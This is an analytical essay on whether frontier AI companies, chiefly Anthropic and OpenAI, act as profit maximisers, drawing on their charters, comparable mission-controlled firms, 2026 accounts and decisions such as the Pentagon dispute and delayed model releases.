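Meta's experience suggests that protecting a company from shareholders' demands for quick returns can also let it ignore their complaints about harm to the public. For years Meta resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, The Straits Times reports. Listening to those shareholders might have protected both children and profit.

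Founder control is too common to be a sign of a mission. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The founders' extra votes may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them. But the figures suggest that a founder who wanted only profit could also have good reasons to create shares with extra votes.

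### The same decision under different charters

The table applies these rules to four decisions an AI company might face. The column for ordinary companies covers Alphabet and Meta. It also broadly covers SpaceX, although SpaceX is a Texas company.

| May the directors... | Ordinary company | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold back a profitable model to protect the public? | Yes, if they can tie the delay to long-run value | Yes | They must, if they judge that the mission requires it |
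| release a model despite their testers' doubts? | Yes | Yes, if they are informed and disinterested | Yes, unless they judge that the mission requires them to wait |
| keep the price of AI high to protect workers' pay? | Yes, if they can tie it to long-run value | Yes | Yes |
| sell the company to a more careful bidder for less money? | No, once they have decided to sell control | Yes | Yes |

The laws for ordinary corporations and public benefit corporations (PBCs) differ most in a sale, which is rare. In ordinary business, an Alphabet director who cares about the public can usually find a commercial reason for caution, while an Anthropic director who cares only about profit can vote for release after recording that she considered the public. A company's legal form is therefore not good evidence of how it will choose. OpenAI's rule for safety is the strictest of the three, but its directors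 still judge what the mission requires.

A standard clause in company charters usually shields directors from paying damages for careless decisions. In the MPower case, the judge suggested that such a clause in the company's charter would probably have protected the committee members in any event. Even a stockholder who proved that a board had neglected the public might therefore win only an order for the board to reconsider.

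Securities law may put more pressure on a listed company. Anthropic now has to publish regular accounts and describe its risks, and Gadinis thinks this incentive for transparency could be as powerful as its corporate structure. If the company told investors that it tested every model thoroughly and an accident showed that it hadn't, shareholders who lost money could sue over the false statement. They could claim only for their own losses, not for the harm to the public. If the company had openly announced that it was cutting its tests, they would have no false statement to sue over.

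## Comparable firms: how mission-controlled companies have behaved elsewhere

OpenAI and Anthropic are too few and too young to provide statistics on how mission-led AI companies behave. But companies in other industries have had similar controls for much longer, including an ice cream maker with an independent board and foundation-owned Danish manufacturers.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School researchers Fried and Reiter looked for companies where the people who guard the mission choose their own successors and can overrule profit-seeking investors. They found only three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

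When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-seat board on which nine independent directors would choose one another. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could block uses of the brand that it reasonably judged harmful to the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled operations and finance.

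For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private, and the board had some influence. The board says it stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008.

In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board insisted, against Unilever's wishes, on ending the licence of the businessman who made and sold the ice cream in Israel, because he also sold it in the West Bank. At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's shares fell by about 6%, cutting its market value by almost $10 billion. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, so the board probably caused only part of the fall. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion, but over several months in which many other things affected the price.

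In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors' attempt to end these sales had made them permanent. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors hurt investors and set back their own mission. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.) The board's lawsuit did win promises from Unilever of $5 million for human rights groups and regular purchases from Palestinian almond farmers, but the board later sued again, saying Unilever had broken these promises.

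Unilever and its successor then dismantled the board. Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in June 2025, saying the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit, and in December it spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In August 2026 a judge dismissed part of the former directors' lawsuit, and days later the company announced three new directors, according to Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

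Brady (2026) reports in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that the brand's sales grew 9% in the first nine months of 2026. The brand still campaigns. In Food Processing's *Ben & Jerry's Shows its New Social Activism* (2026), a spokesperson listed its work on voting rights and refugees, while co-founder Ben Cohen complained that it had shied away from criticising the Trump administration. An owner who cared only about profit would keep the activism that sells ice cream and drop the rest, so it is hard for outsiders to tell such an owner from one who sincerely shares some of the brand's politics.

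### Guardians whom investors can remove

Critics usually say that mission guardians will do too little because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, since nobody can dismiss them and they aren't rewarded for serving the mission well. Fried and Reiter count OpenAI as a second failure. Its directors dismissed Altman partly over safety, but most of them left after he returned, and several safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors.

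They prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of stockholders can end the trust's power. Fried told Gioino that guardians who fear removal can push a company in a certain direction, but "they can't go too far". On this view, the threat of removal makes investors willing to fund the company but leaves the guardians some influence.

The opposing view is that trustees whom investors can remove protect the public least when protection matters most. Suppose that removing the trustees would cost investors $30 billion, because customers and regulators would lose confidence in the company. Investors would then let the trustees block a model that would have earned $10 billion, but would remove them for blocking one that would have earned $300 billion. A company approaching full automation would face many decisions as large as the second.

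Fried and Reiter accept that the power of removal makes guardians more likely to do too little, but they doubt that a large majority of investors would use it if humanity were really in danger. That is plausible for investors who own a little of everything and would lose it all in a catastrophe, but less so if investors disagree about the danger or if the harm would fall on people who own no shares. The risk also depends on who can remove the guardians. Since Anthropic's listing, its founders can apparently overrule the trust with the employees' support, so the people the trustees are supposed to check have much of the power over them.

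The three cases can't settle the argument. Anthropic has avoided a public breakdown since it set up its trust in 2023, but Ben & Jerry's went more than twenty years without one. If trustees keep quiet because they fear removal, outsiders will see the same calm as they would if the trustees agreed with management.

The Ben & Jerry's case also supports the opposing view more than Fried and Reiter allow. Its directors were supposed to be impossible to remove, yet the owner gave away the rights they wanted to withhold, stopped funding the foundation and rewrote the rules on who could serve as a director. Fried and Reiter reply that the former directors are challenging the new rules in court, and that for more than four years everyone behaved as if the directors could not be removed. Still, the directors failed at least partly because they had too little power. They could object to the company's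 actions but did not control its managers or its money.

### Companies that belong to foundations

Larger samples come from northern Europe, where founders often leave their companies to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit whose main goal is usually to preserve the business. Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk are Danish examples. *The Performance of Danish Foundation-Owned Companies* (Børsting, Kühn and colleagues, 2014) estimates that such companies account for 5% to 10% of Denmark's economic activity and most of its stock market value. The paper compares foundation-owned companies with others from 2000 to 2012, using data on about 78 foundation-owned companies a year, or 1,010 yearly observations in total.

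| Average, 2000–2012 | Foundation-owned companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Net income as a share of assets | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Yearly sales growth | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| Debt for each $1 of owners' capital | $1.70 | $2.90 |

The foundation-owned companies had lower but steadier earnings, and the researchers found no difference in profitability after adjusting for risk. Several Danish foundations that own companies, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, helped fund the research.

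In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often and survive longer. This resembles Dutta and Radner's model, in which the companies that last are those that pay out less than a profit maximiser would. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* reports that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of company. But part of that longevity comes from Danish law, which prevents a foundation from dissolving itself while its purpose remains valid, unless it goes bankrupt.

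Other studies disagree about profitability. According to Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, Copenhagen Business School economist Steen Thomsen presented a study of 318 listed companies from 2000 to 2020 in which foundation-owned companies were more profitable than similar family-owned and investor-owned ones. Draheim and Franke (2017) found that foundation-owned companies in Germany had slightly weaker financial performance. Earlier work that Børsting and colleagues review found that listed foundation-owned companies did better than comparable firms and unlisted ones did worse. The result seems to depend heavily on which companies are in the sample.

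Selection could explain much of this. Suppose 50 of 100 companies are strong, with a 90% chance of surviving for twenty years, and the other 50 are weak, with a 30% chance. If the founders of ten strong companies leave them to foundations, about 90% of the foundation-owned companies will survive, compared with 57% of the others, even if the foundations do nothing to help. Researchers can compare companies of similar size in the same industry, but they can't observe everything a founder knew. Even matching by size is difficult in Børsting and colleagues' data, because the foundation-owned companies had about six times the assets of the others.

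Better evidence would come from companies whose founders chose a foundation because they had no heir able or willing to take over. Lacking an heir probably has little to do with a company's prospects, so these companies should be more like those that stayed in the family.

The foundations' aims matter more to the question of pure profit maximisation than the size of any gap. Fried and Reiter note that the trust behind the chocolate maker Hershey has a duty to keep funding a school, so its trustees want Hershey to be profitable. The Novo Nordisk Foundation is supposed to give the company a stable basis and fund research and good causes, mostly out of the company's payouts. A nonprofit can therefore control a company that behaves much like a profit maximiser.

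In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Henry Hansmann and Thomsen find that foundation-owned companies perform better when the foundation's board keeps its distance from the company's managers. They suggest that a distant board sees the company roughly as outside, profit-seeking owners would. The foundations with the best financial results may therefore be the ones that act least like guardians of a mission. OpenAI has the opposite arrangement, since most of its foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

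There is some evidence that foundation-owned companies treat the public better. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study across 28 countries in which these companies scored about 8 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. Such ratings partly reward good reporting and don't measure how much profit a company gave up. Founders who leave their companies to a foundation may also have run them more considerately beforehand.

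### Listed public benefit corporations

The companies legally most similar to OpenAI and Anthropic are other PBCs, but few had listed their shares before Anthropic did. In 2021, Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC, with almost unanimous support from shareholders. Its new purpose was to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs where it operates. A software company that cared only about profit would also want productive customers, so the vote is weak evidence about whether shareholders would accept lower profits.

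The insurer Lemonade and the glasses retailer Warby Parker were already PBCs when they listed, in 2020 and 2021. Lemonade gives some of the money left over after claims to charities that its customers choose. This could reassure customers that it gains less by refusing their claims, as contract-failure theory predicts. Warby Parker donates a pair of glasses for every pair it sells, which is also good advertising. Both missions cost money, but they rarely force either company to choose between its main product and the public interest.

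Etsy gave up its B Lab certification in 2017. To keep it, the company would have had to become a public benefit corporation, which then required holders of two-thirds of its shares to approve. Investors were pressing for higher profits, and the board had just replaced the chief executive. Delaware has since lowered the threshold to a simple majority, which made Veeva's conversion easier than Etsy's would have been.

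Share prices can't show whether the legal form mattered. Etsy's shares rose more than tenfold by 2021, while in 2022 Lemonade's and Warby Parker's fell to less than half of their first-day closing prices. But online shopping boomed during the pandemic, and most young technology companies lost value in 2022. If a typical company's yearly return differs from the market's by about 40 percentage points in either direction, the average difference for three companies over five years would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Detecting an effect of 2 points a year would take about 1,600 company-years of data, such as 100 companies over 16 years.

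Comparing returns could mislead even with a large enough sample. If investors know that a company will give up 10% of its profit every year, they will pay about 10% less for its shares and then earn the same return as they would from a profit maximiser. A study would have to measure the change in share price when the company announced its conversion.

Fried and Reiter cite Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, who doubt that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form can turn directors away from maximising shareholder value. The record of the listed PBCs doesn't contradict them, but it contains few decisions that would have tested their view.

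### Google's motto

In their 2004 letter to investors, Google's founders justified "Don't be evil" by arguing that a company that does good things for the world would serve shareholders better in the long run, even if it gave up some short-term gains. That argument is consistent with maximising long-run profit.

Google's motto, "Don't be evil", had no legal force, so only people the company wanted to keep, such as its employees, could hold it to the motto. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In the same year it removed the motto from the preface to its code of conduct, though a mention remained at the end. In February 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons, and no outsider had the legal power to stop it.

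Unilever and Magnum needed more than four years and several lawsuits to get past the Ben & Jerry's board, while Google only had to edit a web page. The mission seems to have been slower and more expensive to abandon where it was legally binding, which is useful if the danger passes in the meantime. Fried reasoned similarly about OpenAI, telling Gioino that its removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement mattered little because the foundation kept its veto over safety.

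### How AI companies differ

An AI company would find it hard to copy the foundation-owned companies' conservatism. At the growth rates in the Danish data, a foundation-owned company's sales would rise by 84% over 13 years and an ordinary company's by 132%. Anthropic's revenue was higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) warns that foundation-owned firms may run short of capital if they can't sell shares to the public. Anthropic's low-vote shares avoid that problem, but it and OpenAI still need investors to keep buying. This gives outsiders a kind of influence that they don't have over a Danish brewer with little debt.

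Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, had a single owner, Unilever, that already controlled its managers and money. This probably applies to firms building full automation too, with the founders in Unilever's place. If a guardian can appoint directors but depends on managers for information and on investors for funds, the managers and investors may be able to work around it.

The guardians of an AI company need the power to stop a release themselves, because winning a lawsuit afterwards would be too late. The Ben & Jerry's directors filed their second lawsuit in November 2024, and it was still going on two years later, by which time most AI models on sale when they filed would have been out of date. A court can issue an urgent order, but it would have to judge a technical danger within days or weeks.

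The case against overactive guardians is weaker when the possible harm is large. Suppose blocking a model costs its company $20 billion, and a dangerous model would do $500 billion of damage to the public. A guardian who blocked ten harmless models for every dangerous one would cost investors $220 billion and still leave society better off. An equally error-prone guardian at an ice cream company would probably do more harm than good. Investors would object in both cases, because most of the benefit of the AI guardian's caution goes to other people.

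The calculation assumes that nobody else releases the dangerous model. If a rival released an equally dangerous model a month later, the guardian would have cost its investors the same amount but delayed the damage by only a month.

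## Company accounts: what revenue, spending and share prices show

The frontier AI companies have published only a few years of accounts, and most of those years show losses. A pure profit maximiser that expected a vast market would also choose to lose money, so the losses don't show that the companies put something ahead of profit.

### Why a profit maximiser may lose billions

Suppose a company can choose between two plans. Under the small plan, it sells an existing product and earns $1 billion a year for ever. At an interest rate of 10%, that is worth $10 billion today ($1 billion / 0.1). Under the large plan, it loses $20 billion a year for five years while trying to build AI that can do most paid work. It has a 20% chance of succeeding, after which it earns $100 billion a year for ever. If it fails, it earns nothing.

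The five years of losses have a present value of $76 billion. The profits would be worth $1 trillion at the end of the fifth year, or $621 billion today, and a 20% chance of getting them is worth $124 billion. The large plan is worth about $48 billion, almost five times as much as the small one. A pure profit maximiser would choose it and lose $100 billion before making any profit. If it put the chance of success below about 14%, it would choose the small plan and report a profit every year.

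Spending on a mission is hard to find in such accounts. Suppose $2 billion of the $20 billion annual loss comes from safety research that will never earn the company anything. Over five years this costs shareholders $7.6 billion in present value. But outsiders see only the total loss, and a profit maximiser with slightly more expensive computers would report the same figure.

Accounting rules also make a growing AI developer look less profitable than it is, because the company generally has to record research spending as an expense immediately, while the revenue arrives later. For example, a company might train models costing $1 billion, $5 billion and $25 billion in successive years, with each earning twice its training cost the following year. The company would lose $3 billion in the second year and $15 billion in the third, even though every model was profitable.

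### Anthropic's results

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before its listing. The table combines figures from the amended prospectus of 2 November, as quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, with the net losses in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year figures minus the second-quarter figures.

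| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | $14.4 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | $66.3 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | −$1.3 billion | $104.0 billion |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business. The net loss is far larger because Anthropic raised money by selling convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion this way, and the shares the lender can claim rise in value to $10 billion. Accountants treat the notes as a debt that has grown by $9 billion, so the company records a $9 billion loss without paying anyone. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, because they will own a smaller part of the company once the lender takes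 the shares. But the company would have reported no such loss if it had sold ordinary shares at the start.

According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), $94.3 billion of Anthropic's net loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, and another $10.4 billion came mainly from the accounting for financing deals with its partners. Anthropic did not spend these amounts, as its cash balance confirms. Its net losses since the start of 2024 total $154 billion, using the earlier years' figures in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), which is more than the $141.1 billion it has raised since it was founded. Yet it still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

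The operating result is more informative about the company's choices. One of the two main items Anthropic blamed for its third-quarter loss was $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customers wanted more than it had, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A profit maximiser might well pay extra for a few months to avoid losing customers to a rival.

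The second item was a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, equal to 12% of the quarter's revenue. Without it, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The charge looks more like spending on a mission than any other item in the accounts does. It used no cash, presumably because Anthropic gives shares, which leaves the other shareholders owning less of the company. But it may also be a form of pay, since an employee whose favourite charity receives Anthropic shares may be less likely to leave.

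### The other companies

OpenAI's accounts look worse than Anthropic's, but they probably cover an earlier period. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion, its costs at $34 billion and its net loss at $60.4 billion. These figures are probably for 2025, because DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* says OpenAI planned for $13 billion in revenue that year. OpenAI spent $2.60 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent $1.04 per dollar in the first nine months of 2026, down from about $3.05 in the same months of 2025. The two companies could have the same aims and still report such different losses, because a fast-growing company's costs can fall, relative to revenue, from three times to roughly equal within a year.

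Close to half of OpenAI's spending went to Microsoft, which supplies its computing power and owns part of the company. Anthropic has similar ties, including with a direct competitor, SpaceX's AI unit. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay the unit up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity over terms running into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. A founder who cared only about winning the AI race would want to use that capacity for his own models, so the deal suggests that revenue matters to Elon Musk too, but he may have built more capacity than his models could use.

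Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, so neither needs AI to make money soon, and their overall results do not show what it earns or loses. Alphabet's profits also depend partly on its stake in Anthropic. When Anthropic's value rises, Anthropic can record a loss on notes it has issued while its shareholders record a gain. In autumn 2025, Alphabet reported $10.7 billion of gains on shares, partly from Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

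The Tech Portal values Google's stake in Anthropic at more than $100 billion at the offer price, or at least about 7% of the company. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. If Alphabet, Google's parent, cared only about profit, it would therefore put some weight on Anthropic's profits, as in Azar and Vives' model, and would not want to beat Anthropic at any cost.

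### Prices against costs

AI companies do not generally publish their cost of answering a query, which would be the most direct evidence of whether they price close to cost for the public's benefit. The nearest substitute is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. DonanımHaber reported in 2025 that Anthropic's gross margin was minus 94% in 2024, meaning it spent $1.94 to serve customers for each dollar they paid. The company then expected a margin of 50% in 2025 and 77% in 2028.

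Anthropic's accounts for 2026 allow a rough estimate of its margin. The company spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in nine months, but did not say how much of this went on serving customers and how much on research. If all of it went on customers, the margin would be 43%. If half did, the margin would be 72%. Both figures leave out smaller costs, such as customer support. By the Lerner rule, a profit-maximising monopolist would choose these margins if the elasticity of demand were 2.3 or 1.4 respectively. Either elasticity is plausible, so the estimate is consistent with pure profit maximisation.

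A company with no interest in profit would also have to charge more than the cost of answering queries, to pay for training its models. Anthropic's operating costs over the nine months were $34.5 billion and its revenue was $33.2 billion. A nonprofit with the same costs and customers would have had to charge slightly more to break even.

Average margins are also a poor guide to marginal cost. Another query costs Anthropic little more than electricity when it has idle computers that it has already paid for, but may require expensive short-term capacity when its computers are full, as they were in the third quarter. The same price could therefore be far above marginal cost one month and below it another, without any change in the company's aims.

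### What the commitments do to a company's freedom

Anthropic has signed contracts to buy or lease about $895.4 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it computing power and infrastructure. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. The remaining commitments run as late as 2045.

In the short run, these commitments leave Anthropic plenty of room to give up revenue. Its cash at the end of September was almost twice the amount due within a year. The share sale and a private sale of shares in November raised another $107.3 billion, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), which would bring the total to about $239 billion. If Anthropic sold nothing for two months, it would lose about $11 billion of revenue at the third-quarter rate, or less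 than 5% of that cash. It could therefore afford to delay a model by two months in 2026.

They might be right a few years later. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, the commitments average about $116 billion a year, which is 1.7 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. The company has to grow a great deal just to pay for its computers, before paying any staff. Many of its customers can stop spending at any time, as the Los Angeles Times points out, and five of them provide about a quarter of its revenue.

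The contracts also make it more expensive to hold back a model. Suppose a new model would bring in $10 billion and use $6 billion of computing power. If Anthropic could cancel the computing power, holding back the model would cost it $4 billion. If it has to pay anyway and can't use the capacity for anything else, holding back the model costs the full $10 billion. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026) reports that the first prospectus listed at least $518 billion of commitments. Reuters calculated, according to the article, that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of them or would have to pay regardless of how much it used.

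Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool, so it could soften this by slowing the training of new models and using the freed computers to serve customers with existing ones. In a quarter when demand exceeds capacity, that might even raise its profit. The commitments therefore discourage a company from withholding a finished model much more than from training the next one slowly. Anthropic could also rent capacity to others, but this would work badly if the whole industry held back at once, because nobody would need the spare computers.

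Some of the planned spending is flexible. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that the $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments because their amounts are not fixed. An earlier version of the SpaceX contract also allowed either side to leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital (2026). Such a clause would make it cheaper for Anthropic to slow down, but would also let a rival take away part of its computing power.

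Signing these contracts does not prove a commercial motive, because a company that thought the world would be safer if it stayed ahead would sign them too. The contracts are better evidence of Anthropic's future conduct than of its motives, since whoever runs the company in 2029 will have to find the money whatever the founders intended.

Several companies that Anthropic will pay are also its investors. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares in the private sale. A chipmaker with a small stake in Anthropic may gain more from selling it chips than from a higher share price, and would lose on both if Anthropic decided to slow down.

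### What investors paid for

Anthropic's listing tested whether investors would buy shares in a company that had warned them about its mission. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to value the shares less. The prospectus then warned that the company's governance could lead to decisions against shareholders' financial interests, even in the long term.

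On 10 November Anthropic proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it sold 980 million at $83, and investors had ordered about six times as many as were available. The next day the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17.

The sale proves that enough investors accepted the terms, but the $83 share price doesn't show whether the mission cost Anthropic money, because we can't observe what the shares would have been worth without it. If investors expected the mission to reduce profits by 10%, they would pay $83 for shares that would be worth $92 in an identical company without it. If they expected it to have no effect on profits, the shares would be worth $83 either way. If they believed that it helps the company recruit, which Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports as one of the prospectus's claims, the shares would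 be worth less than $83 without it.

Estimates of the company's value differ too much to show whether its shares trade at a discount of, say, 5% because of its mission. PitchBook's estimate was $79 a share, and the research firm Morningstar's was $92. The price also fell by 13% between the opening and the close on the first day of trading. In the autumn some investors cut their valuation of the whole company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, but according to The Standard this followed an event at which Anthropic disclosed details of its finances.

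The first-day jump in the share price is not a sign of enthusiasm for the mission, because companies commonly sell their first shares for less than the market will pay. At the closing price, the 980 million shares sold would have raised $13.9 billion more. Investors who disliked the terms could also buy something else, and since the shares sold were only about 7% of those outstanding, the buyers were the investors who minded the terms least.

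It is also unclear how much profit the buyers expected Anthropic to sacrifice. CBS News quotes finance professor Jay Ritter as saying that long lists of risks are common in such filings, so some buyers may have treated the warnings as routine. Mowshowitz thinks the first prospectus played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the company would slow down at the frontier only if the rest of the industry did too. Buyers who agreed with him would not have expected it to give up much profit.

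Investors were paying for a much larger company than today's. At the first day's closing price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.27 trillion. An investor wanting a 10% annual return would need $127 billion of profit every year to justify that price, which is almost twice the company's current annual revenue. If the company grows that much, holding back a model will cost it far more than it does now.

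Anthropic's share price could provide better evidence later. If the company unexpectedly withheld a model and its shares fell by 2% more than the market, investors would be estimating the cost at about $25 billion. But the managers might still have expected to recover that money through the delay.

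## Company decisions: cases where profit and mission pulled apart

A company's accounts combine thousands of choices, most of them unrelated to its mission. A single decision can be more informative if outsiders know what the alternative was. For each decision, it helps to ask what the company gave up, how much that was worth, whether a far-sighted profit maximiser would have done the same, and who could have reversed it.

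### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the American military was using Claude, Anthropic's AI, for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic's contracts did not cover mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department, wanted permission for any lawful use. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and force it to comply under the Defense Production Act. He still refused to permit the two uses. Common Dreams quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying the department would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

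President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. This meant officials could stop government contractors from using Claude too (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). No American company had publicly been given this label before.

In court filings quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the blacklisting put at risk hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work, and possibly "multiple billions" across the whole business. Rao had reason to stress the damage, because Anthropic was asking a judge to stop it. But even a $3 billion loss would have been only about a sixth of a year's revenue at the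 rate of early 2026. Anthropic then grew so fast that the loss doesn't show in its accounts. By Moran's figures, its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times its revenue in the same months of 2025.

A profit maximiser might also have refused. Anthropic had built its reputation on caution, and dropping the two limits in public would have put off some customers and staff. Several employees praised Amodei for refusing. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and had taken in more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. At that rate, $500 million of defence work equals the revenue from about 75 average employees, and losing a few dozen leading researchers could have cost more than the contracts.

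This explanation is less convincing for a loss of billions. Amodei refused after officials had spelled out their threats, so he must have expected some of the cost. A company that cared only about profit would probably have given way, unless it thought officials were bluffing or the courts would stop them. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it for speaking out. But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

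Anthropic took this risk to keep two narrow limits, and it had no general objection to military work. After the designation, it wrote that these two exceptions were its only concerns. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that American forces still used Claude in March to identify targets in Iran, because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove.

Anthropic's managers could have ended the dispute at any time by accepting the government's terms, and nothing in the charter prevented them. But the law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg credit the company's legal design for its refusal, in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). OpenAI's foundation spends its share of the profit on good causes, so OpenAI can present a defence contract as a way to raise money for charity. Eldar and Ørberg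 think Anthropic can't easily do this, because its trust exists to govern the company, not to collect profit. But Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their shares to charity and could have made the same argument. The facts better fit Abiri's view that the outcome depended on the "moral fortitude of a single CEO". He objects to this because he thinks legislatures should decide such questions.

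Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei described this as against Anthropic's "short-term interest", but it may still have helped the company in the long run, for example by stopping Chinese developers from training their own models on Claude's answers. However, Amodei has since written that this practice is not a major commercial threat.

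### Models that companies held back

Anthropic first delayed a release before it had any customers. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and became the best-known company in the field. Anthropic may have given up a fortune, but in 2022 nobody knew how large the market would be, so its managers may not have expected to lose much. Publicity is a less likely motive because few outsiders could have rewarded the company at the time, though Anthropic has since benefited from telling the story.

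Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. They were unusually good at hacking, and in April it gave one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with stronger safeguards. In an October account reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that an immediate release would have been "much more economically rational" and that the company probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead.

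Anthropic took in roughly $11 billion between February and the end of May. If an immediate release would have raised that by a tenth, waiting cost the company about $1 billion in sales, and it may also have lost some of its lead. The computer scientist David Bau (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, which he thought was theatre because OpenAI had nothing at stake.

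A profit maximiser could still have delayed the release. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down a hospital network, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and perhaps a new law. The restricted release also let it show the model to organisations that might become large customers. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the $1 billion these benefits recovered. Anthropic's managers alone decided when the safeguards were good enough, and they could have released the model in March.

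Some of Anthropic's restrictions continually cost it sales. Its filters against biological weapons also block legitimate biologists, and Amodei wrote that competitors use this to win customers. A valuable company has a selfish reason to accept such losses. Suppose looser filters added a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that destroyed the company. At a market value of $1.27 trillion, that risk would cost shareholders about $1.3 billion a year, so a profit maximiser would keep the filters unless they reduced profit by more than that. Insurance might not cover the loss. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

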